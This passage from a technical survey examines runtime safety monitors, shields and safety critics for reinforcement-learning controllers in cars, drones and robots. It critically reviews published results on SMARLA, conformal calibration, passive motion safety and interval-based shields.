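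Some of the published scores make the highway result look better than it is. By step 10, the weighted precision, recall and F1 score were all above 96 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, recall is the share of violations caught, and F1 combines the two. The weighted versions average the scores for safe and unsafe episodes in proportion to the number of each. Only 59 of the 1,000 episodes were unsafe, so their scores get 5.9 per cent of the weight, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a weighted recall of 94.1 per cent. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score that gives both classes equal weight, which was only 82 per cent at step 10.

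The 40 correct predictions and the 46 false alarms both come from the upper-end rule, so 40 of 86 alarms were right, or 47 per cent. However, the weighted recall of 97 per cent at step 15 implies only about 30 errors. Subtracting the 19 misses leaves about 11 false alarms, in which case 40 of 51 alarms were right. The most likely explanation is that the 46 includes safe episodes in which the alarm sounded early and the probability later fell. If so, some of the 19 missed episodes may also have set off an early alarm that faded. A monitor that brakes at the first alarm will brake even if the alarm would have faded, so the count of 46 matters more on a real road.

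Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest that the highway data may have held too little information to predict collisions, and they state that the reasons for the lower score are unrelated to SMARLA. However, their follow-up experiment suggests that SMARLA was partly responsible. When they recorded how often the agent visited each group, instead of only whether it did, the equally weighted F1 score rose to 92 per cent by step 20, so the original version had discarded useful information. It had also combined 115,730 highway states into only 136 groups.

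The improvement came too late for many collisions, though. The score peaks at step 20, but in the new version the average alarm came at step 6 and the average collision about four steps later. False alarms also rose from 46 to 67. Some of the difficulty lies in the task, since the agent can only detect vehicles within a certain range, and a monitor that relies on the agent's Q-values cannot react to a car the agent has not yet detected.

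### How much warning is enough

Zolfagharian and colleagues report that, overall, their monitor predicts violations about halfway through an episode. In Highway Driving, the average alarm came with 45 per cent of the episode left, or about three steps. Whether that is enough time depends on the fallback. With one-second steps, a car that needs 2.5 seconds to stop could use a three-step warning but not a one-step warning.

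The experiments do not test any fallback. After each alarm, the researchers let the episode run to its end to check the prediction. Even 74 steps of warning in Mountain-Car do not prove that the car could still have stopped, because it may already have had too much momentum.

The monitor's own running time also shortens the warning time. SMARLA takes a few milliseconds per prediction, but some newer monitors for robot arms are much slower. *ReAP* (2026) compares several of these on a policy that takes 67 milliseconds to produce an action. Their running times range from about 10 to 776 milliseconds, and a robot arm can move a long way before the slowest one finishes.

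### Finding enough failures to learn from

A good policy rarely fails, so its logs contain few examples of the failures the monitor has to recognise. In SMARLA's highway training data, 222 of 4,000 episodes were unsafe. Zolfagharian and colleagues list this scarcity as a threat to their results and propose adding failures from late in the agent's training, when it already behaves much like the finished policy.

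Another solution is to make the policy worse on purpose. In *MORTAR*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) add random noise to a trained controller's actions while collecting data, which produces a more even mix of safe and unsafe runs. They then train a small neural network to predict a safety score for each state and action. When the score falls below a threshold, the system adjusts the action to raise the score. One drawback is that a drone with jittery controls may crash in different places from one whose policy misjudges a gap.

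The engineers also have to decide which moments of a failed run to label unsafe. Wang and colleagues give every moment the score of the whole run. If a drone flies well for a minute and then hits a wall, its take-off gets the same bad score as its last second. This error partly averages out over enough runs, because many good flights begin with a similar take-off.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use more selective labels. They simulate a four-legged robot and label a state as unsafe only if the robot fails within a fixed number of steps. Later failures count for less because their link to the state is less certain. They also store unsafe examples separately and include a fixed share of them in every round of training. The robot falls less often as it improves, so without this fixed share the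 network could lose its ability to recognize falls.

The choice of horizon limits how early the monitor can react. Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes. A horizon of half a second worked best. A horizon of one second tended to make the monitor too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which reduced the robot's reward and sometimes its success rate. Half a second may be enough for a robot that can steady itself with its next step, but the braking car needs five times as long.

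### Safety critics and excessive caution

Ju and colleagues' network is a safety critic, meaning that it estimates future risk. An early critic, in *Learning to be Safe* (2020), estimates the probability of a later failure from the current state and a proposed action. The agent can then take only actions with a low estimate.

A critic can learn without waiting for the end of each run. In a typical version, if a move leads straight to a collision, training pushes the estimated risk of that move towards 1. Otherwise, training pushes it towards the critic's own estimate for the next state and action. For example, if the drone flies north and the next move has an estimated risk of 0.3, the estimate for flying north moves towards 0.3. Over many updates, the risk spreads backwards from the crash, much as unsafe cells spread backwards from a building when a program computes a shield. The critic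 learns from what happened, so it needs no table of probabilities. But if the next action comes from the current policy, the critic learns the risk of continuing with that policy, which can be high even where full braking would still prevent a crash.

The network also outputs a risk for states unlike any in its training data, where the estimate may be unreliable. If it is too low, the monitor misses an unsafe state. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately overestimates risk to avoid this. During training, its method raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. Unfamiliar actions are therefore treated as dangerous until there is evidence that they are safe.

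This caution can be hard to undo. If the critic wrongly rates an alley as dangerous, the drone avoids it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, describe a related problem for critics that guide a policy's training. If the estimated risk is high everywhere near a hazard, the policy gets little indication of which direction is safer. Their method adds caution mainly where the critic's estimates are uncertain and the predicted cost is above average, and it corrects the most uncertain estimates using similar cases with more certain ones.

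They tested this on simulated tasks that include four with a small car. Cost counts safety violations, so lower is better:

| Critic | CarGoal1: reward / cost | CarGoal2: reward / cost | CarButton1: reward / cost | CarButton2: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.57 / 1.05 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 7.51 / 10.30 |
| Ordinary | 6.60 / 1.02 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 2.48 / 4.04 |
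| Conservative | 6.56 / 1.03 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.45 / 6.49 |
| New method | 6.55 / 0.96 | 8.84 / 5.05 | 6.38 / 6.01 | 7.69 / 6.32 |

The new method has the highest reward in every task except CarGoal1, where all four rewards are nearly equal. Bethell and colleagues claim that it reduces violations by about 40 per cent, but in the CarButton tasks this figure compares it with an agent that has no critic. The ordinary critic had a lower cost than the new method in both of those tasks, as did the conservative critic in CarButton1. The costs also vary widely, by about 2 or more on either side of most CarButton averages. The evidence that the method recovers reward lost to caution is therefore clearer than the evidence that it improves safety. None of the critics brought violations close to zero on these tasks, and the learned value-based filter that Oh and colleagues tested in the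 same family of simulations also had misses.

Several recent monitors also measure the uncertainty of each risk estimate. Ju and colleagues train multiple critics and give most weight to the most pessimistic ones. *SEVI* (2026), designed for robots that learn in the real world, estimates both the risk and its uncertainty with a single network. It uses both to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over.

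An uncertainty measure helps only if it is high where the estimate is wrong. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) tested one popular measure on a robot arm that had learned to pick up sweets by imitating examples. The researchers trained five copies of the policy from different random starting points and treated disagreement between their actions as a warning sign. When an unsafe moment and a safe one were picked at random, disagreement was higher in the unsafe one only 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. Disagreement between critics may work better, but critics trained on the same data can also share mistakes.

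### Newer monitors on real robots

Many of the newest learned monitors are built for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies learn mainly by imitation, and a "failure" usually means a botched task, such as a dropped cube. But the monitoring problem is similar to the one in deep reinforcement learning, and the tests use real robots.

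*ReAP* combines a network that checks the present state for signs of failure with another that predicts the consequences of the proposed action. Its results are given as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so guessing scores 0.5. *ReAP* scored 0.71 at folding cloth, 0.90 at stacking plates and 0.80 at picking up cubes. The best earlier monitors scored 0.69, 0.89 and 0.80 on the same tasks, although no single earlier monitor was best on all three.

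On this measure, SMARLA would score about 0.99 in Cart-Pole and about 0.8 in Highway Driving. The tasks are too different for a ranking, but the near-perfect scores come from simple simulations with only a few variables. Even monitors from late 2026 make many mistakes on real robots.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

A learned risk score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean a 30 per cent chance of failure. Engineers can use conformal prediction to choose an alarm threshold with a known error rate even if the score is not an accurate probability. They need a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training.

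Suppose the engineers have 199 held-out examples of dangerous states and want to miss at most 5 per cent of such states. They run the monitor on all 199 and set it to raise an alarm at or above the tenth-lowest risk score. If the next dangerous state comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the state only if its score takes one of the lowest ten places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5 per cent.

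The argument works however bad the network is, though a useless network would get a very low threshold and raise constant false alarms. The scarcity of failures matters here too, because a 5 per cent limit requires at least 19 dangerous examples and a limit of one in a thousand requires at least 999.

The guarantee covers only the type of example in the calibration set. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates on actions that made a robot spill a bottle, which limits the chance of accepting such an action. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates a monitor called FIPER only on successful runs, which are easier to collect, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does the same for a two-armed robot. Their guarantees limit false alarms but not misses,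 so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy them. In *ReAP*'s comparison, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.80 on cubes and 0.51 on cloth.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, use conformal prediction to let the monitor be undecided. For each new series of sensor readings, they try both labels, "safe" and "unsafe", and keep any that would not make the readings unusual compared with the calibration set. If they keep both, the monitor cannot tell which is correct at the chosen error rate. With a target of 95 per cent, the kept labels included the correct one in close to 95 per cent of tests on simulated machines.

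They also train a second classifier to reject predictions that are likely to be wrong. For a simulated pendulum on a cart, the better of their two monitors made 91 misses in 10,000 tests. The classifier flagged 81 of them, but it rejected 10 per cent of all predictions to do so. If every rejection triggered the fallback, the fallback would take over from the pendulum's controller about one time in ten.

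### When deployment does not resemble the calibration data

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new example with any of the calibration examples would not change the probabilities. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) requires such draws for its guarantee.

Guarantees that assume independent examples do not hold for successive readings from a flying drone, because each position depends on the one before. A common remedy is to treat a whole flight as one example and use its highest risk score. This deals with dependence within a flight but not with changes between flights. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors, new surroundings and shifts in how operators behave as sources of such changes,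 and acknowledges that the guarantees do not strictly hold for deployment data.

Improving the monitor can break the condition too. Cairoli and colleagues retrained theirs on the cases where its predictions were least certain, and added some of those cases to the calibration set. The set then contained a larger share of difficult cases than the machine would normally encounter, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. Still, the surviving labels included the correct one more often than before, typically in 97 per cent of cases or more. A monitor can remain accurate without the guarantee, but engineers then have to check its accuracy by testing.

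In other cases accuracy falls sharply. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a conformal monitor called SAFE on a real robot arm after changing the objects, lighting, clutter and starting position. For one policy, SAFE's F1 score was 0.41, averaged over nine threshold settings. The policy failed so often that predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73.

The researchers then added altered scenes and reworded instructions to both the training and calibration data. This raised the score to 0.54, still below the score for always predicting failure. With a second policy, the same additions raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee, and that performance may still fall if the robot meets a change they did not anticipate.

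*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) allows for a limited difference between calibration and deployment in its calculation. In 50 experiments where the two differed, the ordinary conformal method fell short of its 80 per cent target, while the adjusted method reached it. The adjustment makes the monitor more cautious, and the designer has to decide beforehand how large a difference to allow for.

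## What does an uncertain environment do to a monitor?

The braking car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second if it can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. On a wet road that halves its braking, it needs 50 metres, so a monitor set for dry roads misses every state with a gap between 25 and 50 metres. A half-second delay between the monitor's command and the start of braking adds another 10 metres to the stopping distance.

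| Conditions | Distance needed | Impact speed if the monitor intervenes at 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, no delay | 25 m | No collision |
| Dry road, half-second delay | 35 m | 13 m/s |
| Wet road, no delay | 50 m | 14 m/s |
| Wet road, half-second delay | 60 m | 17 m/s |

A monitor that always intervenes at 60 metres has no misses in any of these conditions, but on a dry road with prompt brakes it intervenes 35 metres too early. If the car can measure the road's grip, the monitor can use a different distance for each surface. However, it will then intervene too early or too late if that measurement is wrong.

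The lorry in this example is stationary and in plain view. In real traffic, vehicles move, sensors miss objects, and designers often have to estimate how likely each outcome is.

### What other road users will do next

Roboticists call a state an inevitable collision state if a collision will eventually follow no matter what the robot does. When the lorry is stationary, these are the failure states and dangerous states, but when it moves, they depend on where it goes. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, the car cannot avoid a stationary lorry, but it can easily avoid one driving away at 10 metres per second. If the lorry is rolling backwards at 10 metres per second, even a 40-metre gap is too short, and the car will still be moving at 6 metres per second when they collide.

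A monitor can therefore identify these states exactly only if it knows the future. Fraichard, a roboticist at the French research institute Inria, wrote in 2017 that his group could design strategies that guarantee no collisions, given an accurate model of the future that reaches far enough ahead. He added that no such model is available in the real world.

*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) considers a robot that sees only part of its surroundings and knows nothing about what other objects will do except their maximum speed. An object could be just out of view, and the area it could reach grows every second. In one of the simulations, the robot can see 80 metres and objects can move at 15 metres per second, so after 5.3 seconds, objects from outside the robot's view could have reached any point that was inside it.

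Beyond that time, no spot is guaranteed to stay free, including the one where the robot stands. A monitor that had to rule out every future collision could not allow any action. In the terms Oh and colleagues use for their perfect filter, the largest safe set would be empty.

Bouraine and colleagues conclude that absolute motion safety, meaning that no collision ever happens, cannot be guaranteed in general. Earlier researchers proved that a robot can always avoid moving objects if it is sufficiently faster than they are, or if every object first appears far enough away. Bouraine and colleagues consider these assumptions questionable in practice, since a delivery robot, for example, may be slower than a cyclist. *Motion Safety with People* also concludes that absolute motion safety cannot be guaranteed in general for robots that share their workspace with people.

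### Being at rest when a collision happens

Fraichard responds with the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." He and his colleagues chose a weaker guarantee, passive motion safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. The robot must now avoid states from which it cannot stop before something might hit it. Bouraine and colleagues call these braking inevitable collision states.

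Their navigation program, PassAvoid, chooses a new action at each time step. It accepts an action only if the robot could still stop in time afterwards, even if every hidden or visible object headed straight for it at top speed. The proof that such an action always exists is short:

1. A robot at rest can stay at rest, so it starts in an acceptable state.
2. If the robot has a braking manoeuvre that would stop it in time, it can carry out the first step of that manoeuvre.
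3. The rest of the manoeuvre will still stop it in time, so the new state is acceptable too.

PassAvoid tests only a sample of possible actions, but the sample always includes the next step of a valid braking manoeuvre, so at least one of the tested actions is safe.

Bouraine and colleagues tested the program in two simulations. In the first, they placed the robot between a fixed object and one moving towards it. The robot slowed down, reversed until it was next to the fixed object, and stopped. The moving object hit it seven seconds into the run. A collision had been inevitable from the start, and the program ensured only that the robot was at rest when it happened. In the second simulation, 22 objects crossed the area without reacting to the robot or to each other. The robot was at rest in every collision, but Bouraine and colleagues do not report how many there were.

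Passive safety does not protect a stationary robot or anyone who runs into it. A car that brakes to a standstill on a motorway satisfies the guarantee even if the lorry behind has no time to react. Bouraine and colleagues mention a stricter version, passive friendly safety, which also requires that the other party had time to stop or steer away. It assumes that the other party is attentive and not hostile. If every moving object followed even the basic rule, no collisions would happen, because a collision needs at least one moving party. The basic rule is of little use to a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in flight.

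The guarantee also depends on the brakes and sensors working as the model describes. On an unexpectedly wet road, a car running PassAvoid could still be moving when it hits something.

### Worst case or probability

Even this weaker guarantee can force a car to drive slowly. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 3 metres from the car's path and could run at 5 metres per second, reaching the path in 0.6 seconds. To be sure of stopping within that time on a dry road, the car would have to pass at no more than 4.8 metres per second, or about 17 kilometres per hour, and do the same for every other pedestrian on the pavement.

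Fraichard describes two ways to model where obstacles will be, one conservative and one probabilistic. A conservative model considers every position each obstacle could reach. This can support a safety guarantee in theory, but the sets of positions grow until they cover everything and no safe route remains. A probabilistic model estimates how likely each obstacle is to be in each place. This lets the car keep moving, but its designers can minimise the risk of a collision without formally ruling one out. Fraichard wrote in 2017 that most self-driving vehicles, if not all, relied on probabilities.

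The argument for using probabilities is that pedestrians almost never run into the road. If one in a million does so as a car passes, a car that passes 1,000 pedestrians a day will encounter this about once every three years. Slowing down for all the others would make the car nearly useless in a city, and drivers behind it might take risks to overtake.

The argument for assuming the worst case is that small probabilities add up and the estimates may be wrong. A fleet of 10,000 such cars would meet ten of these pedestrians every day. If the true figure outside a school is one in a thousand, each car there faces a thousand times the expected risk. Errors in these estimates don't affect a worst-case monitor because it doesn't use them. But it does need correct limits on things like pedestrian speed, and a pedestrian on an electric scooter can move much faster than 5 metres per second.

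Designers can combine the two. For example, they can assume the worst case for braking and delay, whose limits engineers can measure, and use probabilities for human behaviour. They can also take the worst case over a range of probabilities, as several recent monitors do to handle limited data.

### When the sensors don't reveal the state

A monitor that knows every probability can still be wrong if two different states look the same to its sensors. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, describe the best that a monitor can do in this situation. They start with the true risk, which is the probability that the machine will violate a safety requirement within the next h steps, given everything that has actually happened to it. The monitor has only the sequence of observations, from which it produces an estimate of the risk between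 0 and 1. The ideal monitor is the one whose estimates have the smallest expected error. If the error is the squared difference from the true risk, the best estimate is the average true risk over all the situations that could have produced those observations:

M*(observations) = E[ true risk | observations ]

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the lorry at 20 metres per second, and its controller is about to brake as hard as it can. On a dry road the car will stop in time, so the true risk is 0, but on ice it will crash, so the true risk is 1. The two surfaces look the same on camera, and one in ten roads that look like this is icy, so the ideal monitor outputs 0.1 every time. This estimate is too high on every dry road and far too low on every icy one, but any other number would have a larger expected squared error.

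Changing the alarm threshold cannot solve the problem. If the monitor raises an alarm at a risk of 0.05, nine in ten alarms will be false, but at 0.2 it will miss every icy road. To do better, the car needs another sensor, such as one that measures road temperature.

Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if its estimate is never below the ideal monitor's. This is a weaker property than it sounds, because a cautious monitor can still underestimate the true risk. For example, a monitor that outputs 0.1 on the icy road counts as cautious.

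### Estimating the ideal monitor from data

A designer needs a hidden Markov model to compute the ideal monitor. The model lists the states the machine can be in, the probability of moving from each state to every other, and the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor uses the observations so far to calculate how likely each state is, then averages the states' risks, weighted by those probabilities.

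Designers usually have to learn the transition probabilities from data, so Skurka and colleagues replace each one with an interval. The monitor then outputs the highest risk under any model within the intervals. The intervals narrow as data accumulate. Suppose the interval for the probability of a skid starts at 1 to 99 per cent, and the designer gives it the same weight as ten observations. If the car then skids in 1 of 10 braking attempts, the interval becomes 5.5 to 54.5 per cent. With 10 skids in 100 attempts instead, it would be about 9 to 18 per cent.

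If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor is certain to be cautious. But the learning method guarantees only that the intervals approach the true values as the data grows without limit. A true skid rate of 8 per cent could easily produce 10 skids in 100 attempts and fall just outside the interval.

The learning program also computes the highest and lowest possible risk for sample sequences of observations and collects more examples wherever the two are far apart. This brought the monitor closer to the ideal in one of the tasks with two robots, but made little difference in a smaller version of the airport task.

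Skurka and colleagues tested their monitor on simulated tasks in which a plane lands while vehicles cross the runway, or one robot tries to avoid hitting another. They also used a game of snakes and ladders as a simple check. They had the exact model of each task, so they could compute the ideal monitor and compare the learned ones with it.

| Test | Ordinary hidden Markov model | Interval model |
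|---|---|---|
| Two robots, 1,001 states | Underestimated the risk in almost half of cases, mostly by a little | Almost always overestimated it |
| Artificial task with parts that the training data rarely reach | Rated some high-risk cases as low-risk | Overestimated the risk where data were scarce |
| Snakes and ladders with some state variables removed | Underestimated the risk in more cases | Also underestimated the risk in a significant number of cases |
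| Two largest airport tasks | Far from the ideal monitor | Also far from the ideal monitor |

The first two rows show the benefit of intervals. An ordinary model treats a probability learned from three examples the same as one learned from three thousand, so its estimates for rare situations, including most accidents, can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty.

In the third row, the researchers withheld part of the state from the learning program. States with different risks then share one entry in the model, and intervals around the probabilities do not fix this. The convergence guarantee no longer applies, and at some alarm thresholds the interval monitor missed more than the ideal monitor did. The interval monitor still did better than the alternatives, and it stayed cautious in the other tasks with withheld variables that Skurka and colleagues discuss.

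The largest tasks had 10,760 and 21,520 states, far fewer than a real airport would have. In the larger one, the full version did not finish within 12 hours, so the results come from a version with fewer variables. The interval monitor tended to err on the safe side, but every method gave estimates so far from the ideal that Skurka and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions. They suspect that the program stopped learning too early and that violations were too rare in the data.

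The interval monitor also outperformed two monitors that learned directly from observations without a model. One was the conformal method from Cairoli and colleagues, which Skurka and colleagues say was designed for machines whose motion is not random. The comparison somewhat favours the interval monitor, because its designers specified which states exist and which transitions are possible. The interval monitor is also slow. In one task it took about 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary hidden Markov model. The drone completes 50 control cycles per second, so a 20-millisecond estimate would take up a whole cycle. Skurka and colleagues did not try to make the monitor faster.

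### Shields that track every possible state

A shield can avoid probabilities by keeping a list of every state the machine might be in. After each action and observation, it adds the states that could have followed and removes those that do not fit the observation. It then allows only actions that are safe for every state on the list.

This is stricter than asking whether each state is safe by itself. Suppose the car is 20 metres from a lorry in fog. It can no longer stop in time, but it could swerve into the free half of the road. Whether the lorry is on the left or the right, the state is safe for a driver who can see it. If the fog hides which side is free, no single action is safe in both cases, so the car is already in danger. The shield has to slow the car down earlier to prevent this.

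*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) combined such a shield with deep reinforcement learning and tested it on six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze without knowing the starting position and escaping from a faster robot that is often out of sight. In the escape task, the agent can spend a turn scanning the whole grid to reduce the number of possible states. In one example, the shield blocked moves to the south and east, and the agent scanned instead.

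Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. The figures are averages over the six tasks:

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Present throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the list of possible states without the shield did not make it safe, because it still had to learn from its own accidents which actions were dangerous. The third row also shows that an agent can come to depend heavily on its shield, since the agent committed a violation in nearly half of the remaining episodes once the shield was gone.

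The count of zero depends on the model, which needs no probabilities but must include every transition that could happen. If it omits one that does occur, the guarantee fails. For a shield that only has to prevent collisions, the model may also include transitions that never occur, though these cause some false alarms.

The amount of computation is the other limit. With n states there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible lists, so each added state roughly doubles the number. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into overlapping parts, computes a shield for each and allows only actions that all of these shields allow. For a maze with 257 states, this cut the computation time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For a maze with 401 states, which is still only a 20-by-20 grid, computing a single shield did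 not finish within the time limit, while the divided version took 1,605 seconds.

### Learning the probabilities without trusting them too much

A shield that allows a small risk requires the probability of each outcome, unlike one that tracks every possible state. The simplest way to estimate these probabilities is to try each action many times and use the observed frequencies.

Using the observed collision frequency as the collision probability goes wrong with small samples. If 20 test flights through a gap produce no collision, the observed frequency is zero and the shield will treat the gap as completely safe, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the collision probability runs from 0 to 17 per cent. After 1,000 flights without a collision, the upper end falls to 0.4 per cent.

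Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from such intervals. They add an adversary to the backward calculation of risk. At each step, the adversary sets each probability to the worst value its interval allows, and the agent then picks the action with the lowest risk. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the real risk cannot exceed the calculated one.

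All the intervals have to be right at once, so each must be wider. For a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval needs a confidence of 99.995 per cent. After 20 collision-free flights, the upper end of the interval for the gap is 41 per cent rather than 17 per cent. After 1,000 flights, it is about 1 per cent.

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also keeps a budget for the total risk of a mission. Heck and colleagues showed that a shield cannot generally enforce such a limit and still permit every acceptable policy, so this shield requires the policy to divide the remaining budget among the possible next states each time it chooses an action. In the example with two streets and a 50 per cent limit, the policy could assign the whole budget to the left street and none to the right before the gust determines which street comes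 next. Under mild conditions, every policy the shield permits is then safe, and for every safe policy it permits one that does almost as well. The drawback is that the learning agent has to manage a budget as well as choose actions.

They tested the method on variants of three simulated tasks, including a version of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but with few or moderate numbers of samples they often missed the required safety level. The interval shields met the required level throughout. With few samples they earned less, and in one Pacman variant the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. As the number of samples grew, their rewards approached those of a shield that used the exact probabilities.

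Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes. Even 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 18 per cent, so the evidence that these shields are safe comes mainly from the proof. The proof requires a simulator that samples from the true probabilities. For outcomes that have never appeared in the data, the designer has to know the possible transitions in advance or assume a minimum probability for each.

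### Updating the shield while the agent learns

A drone company may not have a simulator that can be set to any state, so its only data may come from the flights the drone makes as it learns. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. The agent trains under a shield while the program records what happens. After every 1,000 episodes, the program uses these records to update its estimates of the probabilities and compute a new shield.

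Suppose the interval for an action's risk is 10 to 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower end and allows it. The robust shield can prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would show the action to be acceptable. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and pick a random action on 5 per cent of its steps. This keeps exploration going but leaves those steps unprotected.

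They ran each configuration 100 times in five small environments. In most of these, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that had the true probabilities from the start. The results also depended on how often the program updated the shield. Each entry gives the final policy's average reward and the share of its episodes that were unsafe:

| Episodes between updates | Avoiding another aircraft | Getting past a predator | Flying near a gravity well |
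|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94 / 12.9% | −10.74 / 9.7% | −2.32 / 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.89 / 8.3% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 8.27 / 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.72 / 7.0% | 6.06 / 4.0% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

Frequent updates produced the safest policy near the gravity well but the least safe policy in the other two environments.

The shield was meant to keep the risk over the next 100 steps below 5 per cent, but the final aircraft policy exceeded this in every row. The other aircraft moves at random, so learning its behaviour takes a lot of data. In the meantime, the shield often found no action that met the limit and fell back on those it rated least risky. The robust shield was not the safest choice here. The agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often, which narrowed the intervals there. Less familiar routes still had wide intervals and looked worse, so the shield kept the agent on the first route even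 where a safer one may have existed.

### When the conditions change

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the unknown probabilities stay the same. If they change, old data can make the monitor's estimates wrong. Suppose a car skids in 100 of 10,000 braking attempts during the summer, then in 50 of 100 after the first frost. Combining the data gives an estimated risk of about 1.5 per cent, although the present risk is close to 50 per cent.

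One alternative is to react to signs of change in the surroundings. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, does this for simulated driving. Each action has a cost based mainly on how close the car comes to other vehicles, and each run has a total budget. The shield allows an action if its cost is at most

(remaining budget ÷ remaining steps) × g

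where g is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks when traffic is dense or its density is changing quickly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per step. If the car has used 8 by halfway, the limit falls to 2/50, or 0.04. In dense traffic with g at 0.5, it falls again to 0.02. When the policy's action exceeds the limit, the shield substitutes another one, chosen to keep the car away from other vehicles.

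Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four tasks: merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. The same trained policy, a deep Q-network, drove with and without the shield. The average collision rate fell from 8.22 to 0.69 per cent, a reduction of 91.6 per cent. The reduction was at least 83 per cent in every task. Averaging the published results by how much the traffic varied gives a less uniform picture:

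| Variation in traffic | Collision rate without shield | Collision rate with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.15% | 98% |
| Mild | 7.4% | 0.35% | 95% |
| Average | 9.8% | 1.3% | 87% |
| High | 8.2% | 1.0% | 88% |

The shield reduced collisions in all conditions, but the collision rate with the shield was roughly seven to eight times higher in the two most variable conditions than in steady traffic. In the merging task with the highest variation, the shield reduced the collision rate only from 2.54 to 1.98 per cent, a relative reduction of 22 per cent.

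The exact figures may be unreliable. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the experiments used few random seeds and short training runs. In the merging task, the published standard deviations for collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance are identical in every condition, even though these are different quantities, so some are probably wrong.

The theory behind the shield assumes that an action within the limit always exists. A car boxed in by traffic may have no such action, even though it needs one most in that situation. The experiments also do not show that adapting to traffic prevented the collisions, because they compare the shield only with an unshielded policy. A fixed shield with the same substitute actions might have done as well.

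## What happens when a hazard is missing from the monitor?

When a hazard is missing from the monitor's model, the monitor calculates a risk of zero, or has nothing to calculate, and lets the dangerous action through. Probability intervals don't prevent this, because they only help when the designers have listed a risk, such as a skid, but don't know how likely it is.

### How hazards get left out

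Sometimes a monitor misses a hazard because nobody wrote a requirement for it. Suppose the delivery drone's monitor keeps it at least two metres from every wall and person. The policy finds a short cut ten metres above a school playground, and the monitor allows it because the drone never comes within two metres of a child. If a motor failed, the drone could fall on the children. A rule against flying over crowds would have blocked the route, but the designers never thought of one. Günster, Liu and Peters, in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that some of a robot's long-term safety requirements can be difficult to foresee, and that others are too complicated to write as formulas.

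In other cases the requirement exists, but the monitor never receives the information needed to apply it. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, built a monitor for agents that learn from images. An object detector locates the objects that matter for safety, and the monitor checks each action against their positions. They trained the detector on artificial scenes, made by pasting a picture of each object onto a background. The agents never entered an unsafe state in four simulated environments.

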